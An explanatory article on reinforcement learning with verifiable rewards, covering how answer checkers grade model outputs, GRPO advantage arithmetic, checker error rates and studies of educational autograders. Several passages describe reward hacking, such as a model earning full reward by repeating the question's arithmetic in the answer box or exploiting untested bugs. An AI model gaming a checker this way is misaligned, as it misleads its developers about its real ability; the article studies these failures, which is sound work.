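# Grading errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and their effects on model reasoning

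## How an automatic check becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. The method became widely known a few months later through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

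Training with these rewards can improve accuracy substantially. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the model that was trained at this stage only with rewards, without worked human solutions to imitate. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

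The reward depends on the program that marks the model's answers, called the checker (or, in many papers, the verifier). Checkers sometimes reject correct answers written in unexpected notation and accept computer programs that contain bugs. Training favours whatever earns reward, so a recurring mistake can shape what the model learns. If a checker keeps rejecting correct answers in one notation, for example, training pushes the model towards another. This raises the question of whether the model learns to conform to a format at the expense of being correct.

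### From a response to a reward

Suppose the training data contains the problem "What is 1/2 + 1/4?" and the reference answer 3/4, which the checker will compare with the model's answer. The model is instructed to reason first and then put its final answer in a box. The training system draws several responses, in this example four, which differ because the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) with some randomness. Two responses add correctly, one ending in 3/4 and the other in 0.75. A third adds the numerators and denominators separately and gets 2/6. The fourth multiplies instead of adding and gets 1/8.

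The checker first extracts the final answer, here by reading the contents of the box and ignoring the rest. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* instead took the last number in the response. The checker then normalises the answer by removing spaces and typesetting commands and converting what remains to a standard form, so that 0.75 and 3/4 become the same number. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The four responses receive 1, 1, 0 and 0.

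Normalisation is the laborious part. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes rule-based checkers as relying on a large set of hand-written rules about which expressions are equivalent. Even careful rules fail to match some equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Whether 6/8 should pass for 3/4 depends on what the task asked for. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoids much of the difficulty by changing the questions. For example, if the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrites the question so that the answer becomes a + b + c. The resulting set holds about 17,000 problems, all with whole-number answers.

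This kind of check doesn't evaluate the reasoning, so a response that reached 3/4 through two mistakes that cancelled out would also earn a reward of 1.

Programming tasks need a different comparison, because many different programs can do the same job. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The checker runs each response on a set of prepared inputs, called unit tests, and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For the list 3, 8, 5, the function must return 8. In the simplest arrangement, a program that passes every test earns a reward of 1 and any other program earns 0. The tests cannot cover all of a program's behaviour, so an incorrect program can pass them. For example, a function that starts from zero and keeps any larger number it finds will be correct on every list that contains a positive number. On the list −4, −2 it wrongly returns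 0, but it still earns the full reward if no test uses a list of only negative numbers.

Developers adopted such checks because they take little compute, need no human labels and seemed hard to game. The usual alternative was a reward model, a second neural network that scores responses. Guo and colleagues didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that these networks are prone to reward hacking, in which the trained model finds outputs that score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The compute needed for each check also matters, since their reward-only run graded 512 responses at each of 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million in all.

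### From a reward to an update

A list of ones and zeros does not yet say how to change the model. The most common method for that step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, originally with a learned reward model as the source of the scores. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Tulu 3* used, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the responses to the same problem as its baseline. Each response then has an advantage:

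A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of the response, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in its group. For the four answers to 1/2 + 1/4, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two correct responses get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

The result changes with the number of successes. If a share p of the group is correct and the checker makes no errors, a correct response gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of four this gives:

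| Correct responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

A rare correct response therefore gets a large advantage. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question. If only one response in a group of that size is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi mention, is one of several variants that reduce this effect. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so when one response in four is correct, that response gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each.

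In the first and last rows of the table, all the rewards are equal, so each one equals the mean and every response's advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Such a group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *DAPO* discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. With this step added to a system that already had the paper's other improvements, the AIME score went from 42 to 50. A group gets all zeros when the problem is too hard for the model, or when the model solves it every time but the checker rejects every solution.

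*Tulu 3* uses rewards of 10 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, while *DAPO* uses 1 and −1. This difference doesn't matter in GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Any two values therefore give the same advantages, as long as correct answers get the higher one.

What remains is to turn advantages into a change in the model. GRPO gives every token in a response the advantage of the whole response, then adjusts the model's parameters to increase, on average over tokens and responses, the quantity

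min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the response was sampled. Training pushes ρ up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2, so moving a token's probability more than about 20% in the favoured direction doesn't improve the objective further. The last term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually an earlier version of itself. Some systems, such as *DAPO*, omit this penalty.

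Every part of a response receives the same advantage, so the update cannot single out the part that earned the reward. In the response that ended in 0.75, the addition, the surrounding wording and the choice of a decimal over a fraction all receive an advantage of +1. Training needs many groups to separate the features that regularly accompany reward from those that were there by chance.

### Errors and the rates that describe them

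A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, such as 0.75 when its rules cannot convert decimals. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, such as the faulty function for finding the largest number in a list. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share it rejects, so the two add up to one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. It differs from one minus precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

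Some software-testing papers use "positive" and "negative" the other way round. In these papers, a positive means that a test has found a defect, so a defect the test misses is a false negative. *Discovering Multiple Design Approaches in Programming Assignment Submissions* (KN, Chakrabarti and Gupta, 2021) gives an invented example in which 500 people submit programs to a contest and 300 of the programs are correct. The tests pass 305 programs, including all the correct ones and five with a basic flaw. The paper calls those five false negatives. In RLVR terms they are false positives, and the tests have a recall of 100%, a precision of 300/305 or 98.4%, and a false positive rate of 5/200 or 2.5%.

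Readers more often misread an error percentage because they mistake what it is a percentage of. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 responses that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected and found that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. That is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones. The paper's counts also allow a rough estimate of the share of correct responses that the checker rejected. Xu and colleagues drew four responses to each of just over 250,000 problems, about a million in total. The middle column below assumes that the checker accepted all the other responses and that all of those were correct. The right-hand column keeps the same number of correct responses and shows what the counts would be if the checker had rejected 38.5% of them.

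| Thousands of responses | Estimate from the counts of Xu and colleagues | If 38.5% of correct answers were rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 774 | 530 |
| Correct but rejected (false negatives) | 87 | 331 |
| Wrong and rejected | 139 | 139 |
| Wrong but accepted (false positives) | 0 | 0 |
| Share of rejected answers that were correct | 87 of 226 = 38% | 331 of 470 = 70% |
| Share of correct answers that were rejected | 87 of 861 = 10% | 331 of 861 = 38% |

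The 10% is probably a little low, since the 226,000 exclude responses without a boxed answer and the estimate wrongly counts those as accepted, but the true figure is much nearer to 10% than to 38%. The abstract of *TinyV* confusingly gives the 38% as a share of all the model's responses, which would be about 9%. Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers and state that 14% of correct responses fail the check. That 14% is comparable to the 10%, not the 38.5%, so the two studies roughly agree.

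Another weakness of the share of rejected answers that are correct is that it depends on how good the model is as well as on the checker. For example, suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a weak model solves 100 problems in 1,000, the checker rejects 910 answers, of which 10, or about 1%, are correct. If a strong model solves 900, the checker rejects 190 answers, of which 90, or 47%, are correct. Precision also depends on the model. If the checker also accepted 2% of wrong answers, its precision would be 83% on the weak model's work and 99.8% on the strong model's.

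## What it means for an answer to be correct, equivalent or in the required form

All of these rates depend on which answers count as correct. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judge whether each response matched the reference answer. Its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000 responses. But any judge, human or not, has to apply some standard, and more than one is reasonable. For example, a teacher who asked for lowest terms would mark down 12/36, even though it equals 1/3.

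Four standards are in common use:

- Equivalence: the answer has the same mathematical value as the reference answer.
- Requested form: the answer also has the form that the question asked for, such as a product of factors.
- Input rules: the answer follows the checker's stated rules for entering it, such as putting it in a box.
- Valid reasoning: the answer is right and so are the steps that led to it.

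### Equivalence and requested form

Teachers who set mathematics homework on computers met this problem long before RLVR. Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin (2009), in *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy*, discuss a question that asks for the derivative of sin² 2x. The expected answer is 4 sin 2x cos 2x. A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas by rule, can confirm that a differently written answer is equal to this one, but it will also accept "the derivative of sin² 2x", which only repeats the question. They give that response no marks, although it has the right value. In RLVR, if a mathematics checker evaluates any arithmetic it finds in the answer box, a model asked for 1/2 + 1/4 could likewise write "1/2 + 1/4" there and earn the full reward.

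They propose checking which rules the algebra system needs to show that the two answers are equal. "Underlying" rules, such as a + b = b + a, don't lower the student's mark. "Venial" rules make simplifications that the student should have made, such as replacing 2 × 2 with 4, and an answer that needs them gets 0.8 of a mark in the example. "Fatal" rules are the ones the question tests, in this case the rules of differentiation. If the system has to differentiate to show that the answers are equal, the student hasn't answered the question. The grouping depends on the lesson. For example, a trigonometric identity turns the expected answer into 2 sin 4x, and a teacher could choose not to require that step or could expect it from a class that already knows the identity.

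In a second paper with the same title (2010), Bradford and colleagues consider questions that ask for a particular form. They propose checking separately whether the answer has that form, whether it is mathematically correct and whether the student has finished the work. Without a check on form, a student asked to factorise x² − 1 could be marked correct for returning x² − 1 unchanged. Checking only that the answer is a product isn't enough either, since 1 × (x² − 1) is a product. "Factorise" also has at least five possible meanings. For x⁸ + 16x⁴ + 48, one teacher might accept (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ + 12), while another might want factors with integer coefficients that split no further, which gives (x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2)(x⁴ + 12). The other three meanings allow irrational or complex numbers in the factors and split the expression further.

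STACK, an online assessment system that Sangwin developed, has separate tests for equivalence and form. Its *Equivalence* page lists several versions of equality, from strict to lenient. CasEqual accepts only an expression with the same structure as the teacher's. EqualComAss also allows reordering, so y + 2x matches 2x + y, but x + x + y doesn't. AlgEquiv, the most commonly used, accepts any expression it can show is algebraically equivalent to the teacher's. With simpler quiz software, the teacher must list every acceptable way of writing an answer. Symbolic tests remove the need for such a list but still require careful design, as *A Psychometric and Practical Comparison of Standard Moodle-Based and STACK-Based Step-by-Step Tests* (2026) points out.

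STACK's *Algebraic Form* page describes the form tests. FacForm requires an answer to be both equivalent to the teacher's and factorised. LowestTerms checks only whether an answer's fractions are in lowest terms and ignores the answer's value. In the examples on STACK's *LowestTerms* page, 2/4 fails and 0.33 passes. If the reference answer is 1/3, LowestTerms rejects 12/36 and accepts 0.33, while AlgEquiv does the reverse. A teacher who wants only 1/3 can require an answer to pass both tests.

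A rounded decimal such as 0.33 is a different number from 1/3, so a checker should reject it unless the question allows rounding. If it does, the checker also needs a tolerance. STACK's *Numerical answer tests* page gives a default of 5%, which would accept both 0.33 and 0.32 for 1/3. A separate test counts decimal places and, when two are required, accepts 12.30 but not 12.3.

STACK's *Scientific Units* page describes two families of tests for answers with units, and the teacher has to choose between them. One converts compatible units before comparing the numbers, and the other requires the teacher's own unit. A checker that converts units would accept 180 minutes for 3 hours. Another example from Huang and colleagues, 0.5π and 90°, is harder because the two describe the same angle but people usually leave out the word "radians". If the reference answer is a bare 90, a checker without that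 context compares 90 with about 1.57 and finds that they differ.

### Why no checker can recognise every equivalent answer

AlgEquiv subtracts one expression from the other and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to zero. It can miss a real equality if the simplification stops too early. In an example that STACK's documentation takes from Cardano, ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) is exactly 2, but AlgEquiv cannot establish this. The documentation suggests adding a numerical test in such cases.

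Better rules can repair individual failures, but no set of rules can repair all of them. The mathematician Bjorn Poonen explains why in *Undecidable problems* (2012), with automatic homework graders as the example. The argument starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. By 1970 mathematicians had proved that no such procedure exists. Now take a polynomial p in the variables x₁ to xₙ and build the function

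L = −2 + 4p² + G · (sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₙ)

where G is a positive polynomial that grows very quickly. Since sin πx is zero exactly when x is an integer, the last term vanishes when all the variables are integers. At those points L equals −2 if p is zero and is at least 2 otherwise. Elsewhere, G makes the last term so large that L stays above 1, except very close to an integer solution of p = 0. So L is positive everywhere if the equation p = 0 has no integer solution, and falls to −2 if it has one.

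The functions |L| and L are equal exactly when L is never negative. A checker that could always decide whether they are equal could therefore decide whether p = 0 has an integer solution, which no algorithm can do for every p.

The proof depends on allowing functions such as sine and absolute value. For polynomials, a checker can in principle always decide equivalence by expanding both expressions and comparing the coefficients. Bradford and colleagues remark that undecidable cases don't come up in students' work. A more common problem is that expanding or factorising a large expression can take too long. STACK lets teachers switch off factorising to avoid this, but that makes the test weaker.

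Another approach is to evaluate both expressions at several randomly chosen values and compare the results, as the homework system WeBWorK does. Bradford and colleagues call it "unreasonably effective" for a wide range of calculus problems. It can in principle accept a wrong expression that happens to agree with the correct one at the chosen points.

A comparison can also fail to produce a verdict. The tests on STACK's *Answer tests* page return true, false or "fail", where "fail" means that the test itself didn't work. A reward of 1 or 0 has no equivalent of "fail", so if a training system gives 0 whenever the comparison fails, a correct answer that the checker couldn't process becomes a false negative.

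### What a checker undertakes to accept

Checkers reject some answers only because of their format. A model may write "The answer is 3/4" without the box that the prompt asked for. A correct program may print 8 followed by a space when the test requires an exact match with 8. Whether these rejections are errors depends on the checker's stated rules.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) makes those rules explicit in a "contract matrix", a table of the kinds of answer that each of four checkers is supposed to handle. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. If a checker rejects a rewriting that its contract covers, the rejection is a certified error and needs no human judgment. Xin lists rejections outside the contract separately and doesn't count them as errors. Boxes, units and opening phrases such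 as "The answer is" are in another category, ambiguities of specification, for every checker.

Under this scheme, rejecting the same answer can count as an error for one checker but not for another. Two of the four checkers have contracts that cover unreduced fractions such as 12/36. Whether the contract for Math-Verify, a checking library from Hugging Face, covers them depends on its settings. Xin acknowledges that assigning the contracts requires judgement and has published them so that others can dispute them. The paper is inconsistent about unreduced fractions, which one passage describes as "mathematical non-equivalences". A drawback of the method is that a checker with a narrow contract has fewer opportunities to make a certified error, even though a correct answer it rejects outside that contract still earns 0 in training.

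A format rule can reasonably be treated as part of the task when the prompt states it and the checker enforces exactly that rule. A model that ignores an instruction to use a box has failed to follow the instruction, and an extra space can break another program that reads the output. But often the prompt doesn't state the rule. Bradford and colleagues recount that Davenport once taught a summer school for French teachers, who eventually admitted that "simplify" meant "give me what I expect".

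Rules also vary between checkers, and a model has no advance access to a rule that exists only in a checker's code. According to its *Require Units in Numerical Questions* page, the homework system WebAssign accepts 5280 ft for 1 mi and cannot require a particular unit in a numerical question, whereas STACK can. Xin found that three checkers, all working as designed, accepted between none and about three quarters of boxed answers.

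Educational software can also treat a badly entered answer differently from a wrong one. STACK's input field for units rejects 9.4 m − 53 cm as invalid, and if a student types "mhz", it suggests MHz or mHz. A reward of 0 for both badly formatted and mathematically wrong answers loses that distinction.

The table applies these standards to the difficult cases, assuming that the reasoning behind each response is sound.

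| Rejected response | Is the rejection an error under equivalence? | When do the other standards change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| 12/36 for 1/3 | Yes | Not an error if the question asked for lowest terms |
| 0.5π for 90° | Yes, if 0.5π is in radians | Not an error if the question asked for degrees |
| 180 minutes for 3 hours | Yes | Not an error if the question asked for hours or the input rules require them |
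| x² − 1 when asked to factorise it | Yes | Not an error, because the question asked for factors |
| 0.33 for 1/3 | No | An error if the question asked for two decimal places |
| 3/4 outside the requested box | Yes | Not an error if the stated input rules require the box |
| Correct program that prints an extra space | Yes | Not an error if the task or input rules specify the exact output |

The most informative way to measure a checker is to count an answer as correct if it has the right value and any mathematical form the question requires, and to record separately whether it broke input rules, such as putting the answer in a box. Otherwise, a model that solves the problem but omits the box may get the same score as one that cannot add.

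### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is correct and in lowest terms, but the method is invalid. Crossing out the threes in 13/39 would give 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3.

A checker that accepts this 1/4 is right if the reward is for correct answers, but gives a false positive if the reward is for sound solutions. A checker can therefore have perfect precision on final answers and much lower precision on solutions. Huang and colleagues compared only final answers with the reference, so a response that reaches the right answer by luck counts as correct in their figures.

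Educational software has mostly done the same. *Blended Mastery Learning in Mathematics* (2017) describes the state of the art as accepting a student's final answer and establishing its mathematical properties. STACK can also examine a student's working with the EquivReasoning test, described on its *Equivalence assessment* page, which checks that all the lines of algebra are equivalent. This can expose two mistakes that cancel out, because the line between them has a different value. The test would still accept crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, since the two fractions are equal.

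To catch that mistake, a checker has to judge why one line follows from another. This is harder with language models, which explain much of their reasoning in prose. Validity is also harder to define than equality. A response might work out the first few cases of a problem, guess the pattern and reach the right formula without proving it. A contestant who did this would get full credit in the AIME, which asks only for an integer, but an examiner marking a proof would want the missing argument.

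## How autograders in education go wrong, and how students respond

Autograders, programs that mark students' work, have graded programming assignments since the 1960s and now also grade mathematics homework and short written answers. They make many of the same mistakes as the graders used in RLVR. Researchers have recorded these mistakes and studied how students respond to them, including how students learn to tailor their answers to the grader.

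The table groups the errors by cause. No single study uses this grouping, which combines cases from different subjects and systems.

| What goes wrong | Effect | Would rewriting the same answer change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| The grader cannot read the notation | Rejects correct work | Yes |
| The grader wants a form that the question did not state | Rejects correct work | Yes, if the student guesses the form |
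| The answer key or a test is wrong | Rejects correct work | No |
| The tests demand one particular implementation | Rejects correct work | Only if the new version behaves as the tests expect |
| The grader crashes or runs out of time | Rejects correct work, or gives no verdict | No, though resubmitting it might |
| The tests are too few or too similar | Accepts wrong work | No, as long as the bug stays untested |
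| The tolerance is too wide | Accepts wrong work | No |
| The grader relies on surface cues such as keywords | Accepts wrong work | Yes |

The last column classifies each error by its cause, which limits what a student can learn from it. An error is response-linked if a property of the response, such as its notation, triggers it. Students can learn to avoid that property or, when it gets wrong work accepted, to exploit it. An error is problem-linked if it comes from the problem, its answer key or its tests, so rewording a correct answer doesn't help. A server failure that affects submissions regardless of their content is close to a random error, from which students learn nothing about how to write their answers.

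### Correct work that autograders reject

Notation causes the simplest rejections. Cengage's *Count Responses With Syntax Errors As Submissions for a Section*, a help page for WebAssign, lists answers that the system treats as syntax errors, including 5,000 instead of 5000 in a symbolic question and 3(14) instead of 3*14 in a numerical one. According to an older WebAssign manual, such answers never count as correct, but the instructor can decide whether they use up an attempt.

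Autograders can also reject equivalent wording. The University of Washington's *WebAssign Advice* tells students to type exactly "DNE" when a problem asks for it, because the system marks "undefined" and "does not exist" wrong. WebAssign also marks an ordered pair wrong if the student adds parentheses that the page already shows. Because the problem asks for "DNE", rejecting "undefined" follows the input rules, but it is an error if equivalent answers should be accepted.

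The rules for typing mathematics also differ between systems. *Linear syntax for communicating elementary mathematics* (Sangwin and Ramsden, 2007) compared the syntax of five computer algebra systems and found surprising variety even at an elementary level. A better interface can prevent some of the mistakes this causes. *Evaluating student response to WeBWorK, a web-based homework delivery and grading system* (Roth, Ivanchenko and Record) reports that new interface features halved the number of errors students submitted by the third year of the study. This suggests that many of the errors came from entering answers rather than working them out.

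Other answers fail because the grader requires a form that the student wasn't told about. Nicole the Math Lady's *Why is my student's answer being marked wrong*, a help page from a provider of online mathematics lessons, gives this as one of two common reasons for rejecting a correct answer. The student may have entered a fraction where the key has a decimal, or left a fraction unsimplified. *Troubleshooting WAMAP* (2019), a student guide to another homework system, covers the order of terms in an answer, rejections over a ten-thousandth of a percent, and faulty questions. Help pages show which rejections people ask about but not how often those rejections happen.

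The effect of a faulty key is easier to measure in programming, where researchers can rerun thousands of old submissions. Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024), in *Automating Autograding*, did this for 26 problems from an introductory C programming course. They gave GPT-4, now an old model, each problem and the instructor's reference solution, and had it write a test suite. The expected outputs came from running the reference solution on the test inputs. The generated suites accepted 92.8% of the correct student programs.

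Four bad tests on two problems caused 1,224 of the 1,234 false rejections, while on 23 of the 26 problems the suites accepted every correct program. In one of the two problems, students had to replace the letters of a string between two positions and were told that the positions would be valid and in the right order. The generated tests nevertheless included a negative starting position and a start that came after the end. The reference solution's output for these inputs became the expected answer, and 861 correct programs that printed something else failed. On the other problem, only 5 of 368 correct programs passed.

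Tests can also be too strict about details the problem leaves open. Suppose an assignment asks for a binary search tree, which stores numbers in left and right branches, without saying where duplicates go. A student who puts them on the left may write a test that requires them to be there. If the instructor's solution also puts them on the left, the test looks valid, but it will reject every correct program that puts them on the right.

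In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2018) measured how different sets of tests affected grading on four assignments from an introductory course at a selective American university, where students submit tests along with their programs. They graded every program with the instructor's tests alone, and then again after adding all the student test suites that the instructor's solution passed. For a third grading, they wrote several correct solutions that differed wherever the assignment left a choice, and used only the student suites that all of these solutions passed. The table gives the share of programs that each method labelled faulty.

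| Assignment | Instructor's tests only | With student suites checked against one solution | With student suites checked against several solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document comparison | 34% | 98% | 46% |
| Recommendation system | 35% | 97% | 35% |
| File system commands | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| MapReduce (a data-processing method) | 28% | 89% | 57% |

If the last column is right, 43% of the MapReduce programs were correct, but the method that checked the student suites against one solution accepted only 11%. It therefore rejected about three quarters of the correct programs. The last column is an estimate, because an overly specific test is kept if none of the extra solutions conflicts with it. For the recommendation system, no student suite passed the check, so the third method used only the instructor's tests and its result had to be 35%.

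Some tests check more than the answer. Alkafaween and colleagues found ten programs that correctly detected palindromes but failed because they reversed the word in memory and the tests printed the word along with the result. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a review of 121 papers, reports that tests requiring exact output or preset function names are common. Instructors often respond by setting short, tightly defined assignments, which are easier to test.

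Crashes seem to be rare in well-run systems. Challen and Nordick (2025), in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, report that server restarts kept their system from grading 311 of 851,192 homework and practice submissions (0.04%) in one term. Even without a crash, an autograder can give the same program different verdicts on different runs. For example, a C program that reads past the end of an array may print the right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

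### Wrong work that autograders accept

*Diagnosability, Adequacy & Size* (Clegg, McMinn and Fraser, 2022) gives an example in which the same faulty program gets different grades depending on the tests. The program is a function that should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. If the only test uses the inputs 3 and 2, the function passes with a grade of 100%. Adding a test with 2 and 3 lowers the grade to 50%. In another suite, each of the two tests checks the larger number in both positions, so both fail and the grade is 0%.

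Clegg and colleagues then graded real student programs for five Java classes with many test suites drawn from the same pools of tests. Each grade was the share of tests passed. A typical program's grade varied between suites with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

When a program must pass every test, a test suite that covers too few cases can give faulty programs full marks. Alkafaween and colleagues found that the instructor's suites accepted 14.6% of the faulty programs, compared with 0.2% for the generated suites. Most of the difference came from a problem on reversing the digits of a number, where the instructor's tests accepted 789 programs that failed on inputs such as 0 or 1000.

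Those rates depend on how the researchers decided which programs were correct. They counted a program as correct if both suites accepted it and as faulty if both rejected it, and they inspected only the 3,568 programs on which the suites disagreed. The results therefore omit any bug that both suites missed, and the true share of faulty programs accepted could be higher for both. The method also gave the instructor's suites a recall of 100%, but that figure leaves out any correct program that both suites rejected. The researchers excluded another 1,051 disagreements from the rates because the programs behaved unpredictably or the problem was ambiguous.

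Wrenn and colleagues had refined their instructor's tests over several years, but the tests still missed many faulty programs. On the document assignment, 63% of students wrote a test suite that caught at least one faulty program the instructor's tests had missed. On MapReduce, the instructor's tests labelled 28% of programs faulty and the best method labelled 57% faulty, so the instructor's tests accepted about half of the faulty programs.

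Challen and Nordick try to prevent thin testing by generating tests from the reference solution. Their system makes small changes to the solution, such as replacing < with <=, to produce programs that should be wrong. It then runs random inputs until it has exposed every altered program. For one question about whether three numbers are in increasing order, it needed 21 rounds of inputs to expose nine altered programs. Random inputs can still miss special cases. If a function should return true only for 88 and 888, the question's author has to supply those numbers.

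Their system defines correct behaviour by the reference solution. This avoids mistakes in copying expected answers, but it can turn an accidental choice in the solution into a requirement, as in the binary tree example. Question writers can loosen the comparison where they foresee the problem. Challen and Nordick have never had to drop a quiz question for inaccurate grading, but they observe that students complain loudly when the system rejects correct code and less when it accepts wrong code. A lack of complaints is therefore better evidence that the system accepts correct code than that it rejects wrong code.

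Some students deliberately exploit incomplete tests. Challen and Nordick have seen students try to list the expected output for every test input instead of solving the problem, and their system rejects programs with far more branches than the reference solution. Messer and colleagues describe a more common defence, hiding some or all of the tests.

In numerical questions, a wide tolerance has a similar effect to a thin test. *Jonah's Tips for Not Having WebAssign Mark Your Problems Incorrectly* warns students that a value rounded too early may be close enough to pass part (a), but the error grows in later steps. Wrong methods can also pass. With STACK's default tolerance of 5%, a student who uses 3 for π when calculating the area of a circle will be 4.5% out and get full marks.

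Graders of written answers make a different kind of mistake, because they may score the words without capturing what the sentence means. *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes one that the University of Illinois used in an introductory computing course. Students read a short piece of Python code and explained in plain English what it did. The grader weighted single words and pairs of neighbouring words, based on earlier answers that people had marked, and accepted an answer if its total was high enough. Some wrong answers passed, because an early "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence while leaving most of its word pairs unchanged.

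The same design also rejected some correct answers. "Returns whether x is odd or even" could fail because it contains two words that usually belong to competing answers, and so could an answer with unusual wording, such as "largest variable" instead of "largest number". The grader rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted 15% of wrong ones. The instructor chose this balance, believing that false negatives would do more harm.

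More sophisticated short-answer graders also have this weakness. Researchers have fooled them by shuffling the words of real answers and by adding adjectives and adverbs to wrong ones.

### How students learn to write for a grader

Hsu and colleagues surveyed 49 students who had used the Illinois grader for a term and interviewed another 22. On average, the students believed it rejected 48% of correct answers, nearly five times the true rate. They estimated on average that it accepted 17% of wrong answers, close to the true 15%, but most interviewees had never considered that this could happen until the interviewer mentioned it. About 90% of the students thought false negatives were more common than false positives, when the reverse was true.

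More than three quarters of the students believed the grader looked for keywords, which was roughly right. The 22 interviewees had based their answers on such theories. Thirteen imitated the model answers that the system showed after each attempt and looked for patterns in what it accepted. Half thought the grader preferred technical terms, such as "concatenate" rather than "combine words". Four tried to memorise model answers or keywords in case the same question came up again. One of them described the homework as a guessing game even when the concept was clear.

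Students' theories about how the grader worked could also backfire. One student wrote long answers to fit in as many keywords as possible, unaware that some words carried negative weights and that longer answers usually scored lower. Nobody reported getting nonsense accepted, and 15 interviewees thought gaming the system would take at least as much effort as answering properly.

These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so they don't establish how much the grader changed the class's writing. Imitating a model answer can also be a good way to learn precise language. The clearest sign of wasted effort is that seven interviewees disliked having to study what wording the grader accepted when they felt they already understood the code.

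*Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (Azad, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports what students submitted on an exam in the same course. Students had three attempts at one of these questions and received full credit if any attempt succeeded. Between attempts, they learned only whether the grader had accepted their answer. The researchers hoped that students whose correct answers were rejected would reword them.

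All the students whose correct first answer the grader rejected eventually got credit, 73% of them on the second attempt. But retries also gave students who didn't know the answer more chances to guess. Among students who had not written a correct answer, the share who got credit rose from 14.9% after one attempt to 32.9% after three.

Rejection also led some students away from correct answers. After a false negative, 57% of new attempts reworded the answer and the other 43% changed its meaning. A few students whose first answer was correct finally got credit for a wrong one, so the grader had in effect trained them, within a single exam question, to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

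Appeals did little to identify the grader's mistakes. Of the 203 students who ended without credit, 69 appealed, and 4 of them had been right, compared with 3 of the 134 who didn't appeal. With only seven wrongly graded students, the study could not have detected a modest ability among students to spot grading errors, but most appeals were clearly mistaken. Appeals might work better where students have only one attempt, since more false negatives would then remain.

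### What wrong marks do to learning

Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (2023), estimated how each kind of error affects what students can do afterwards. They recruited students from a later year of the Illinois course, which used a similar grader that was about 87% accurate. Each student answered a set of code-reading questions, saw the mark and some model answers, and later answered altered versions of the same questions, in which a "less than" sign might have become "greater than", for example. To produce enough grading errors, the system marked two of the original questions right and two wrong regardless of what the student wrote.

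Twenty-nine students did this in interviews, where a researcher asked them to explain their thinking, and 36 did it alone in an online survey. The researchers could not assign students to write wrong answers, so they used a statistical model to adjust for differences such as confidence and question difficulty. The table gives the model's estimates of how often students got the later question right. The odds are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the wrong mark halved the odds.

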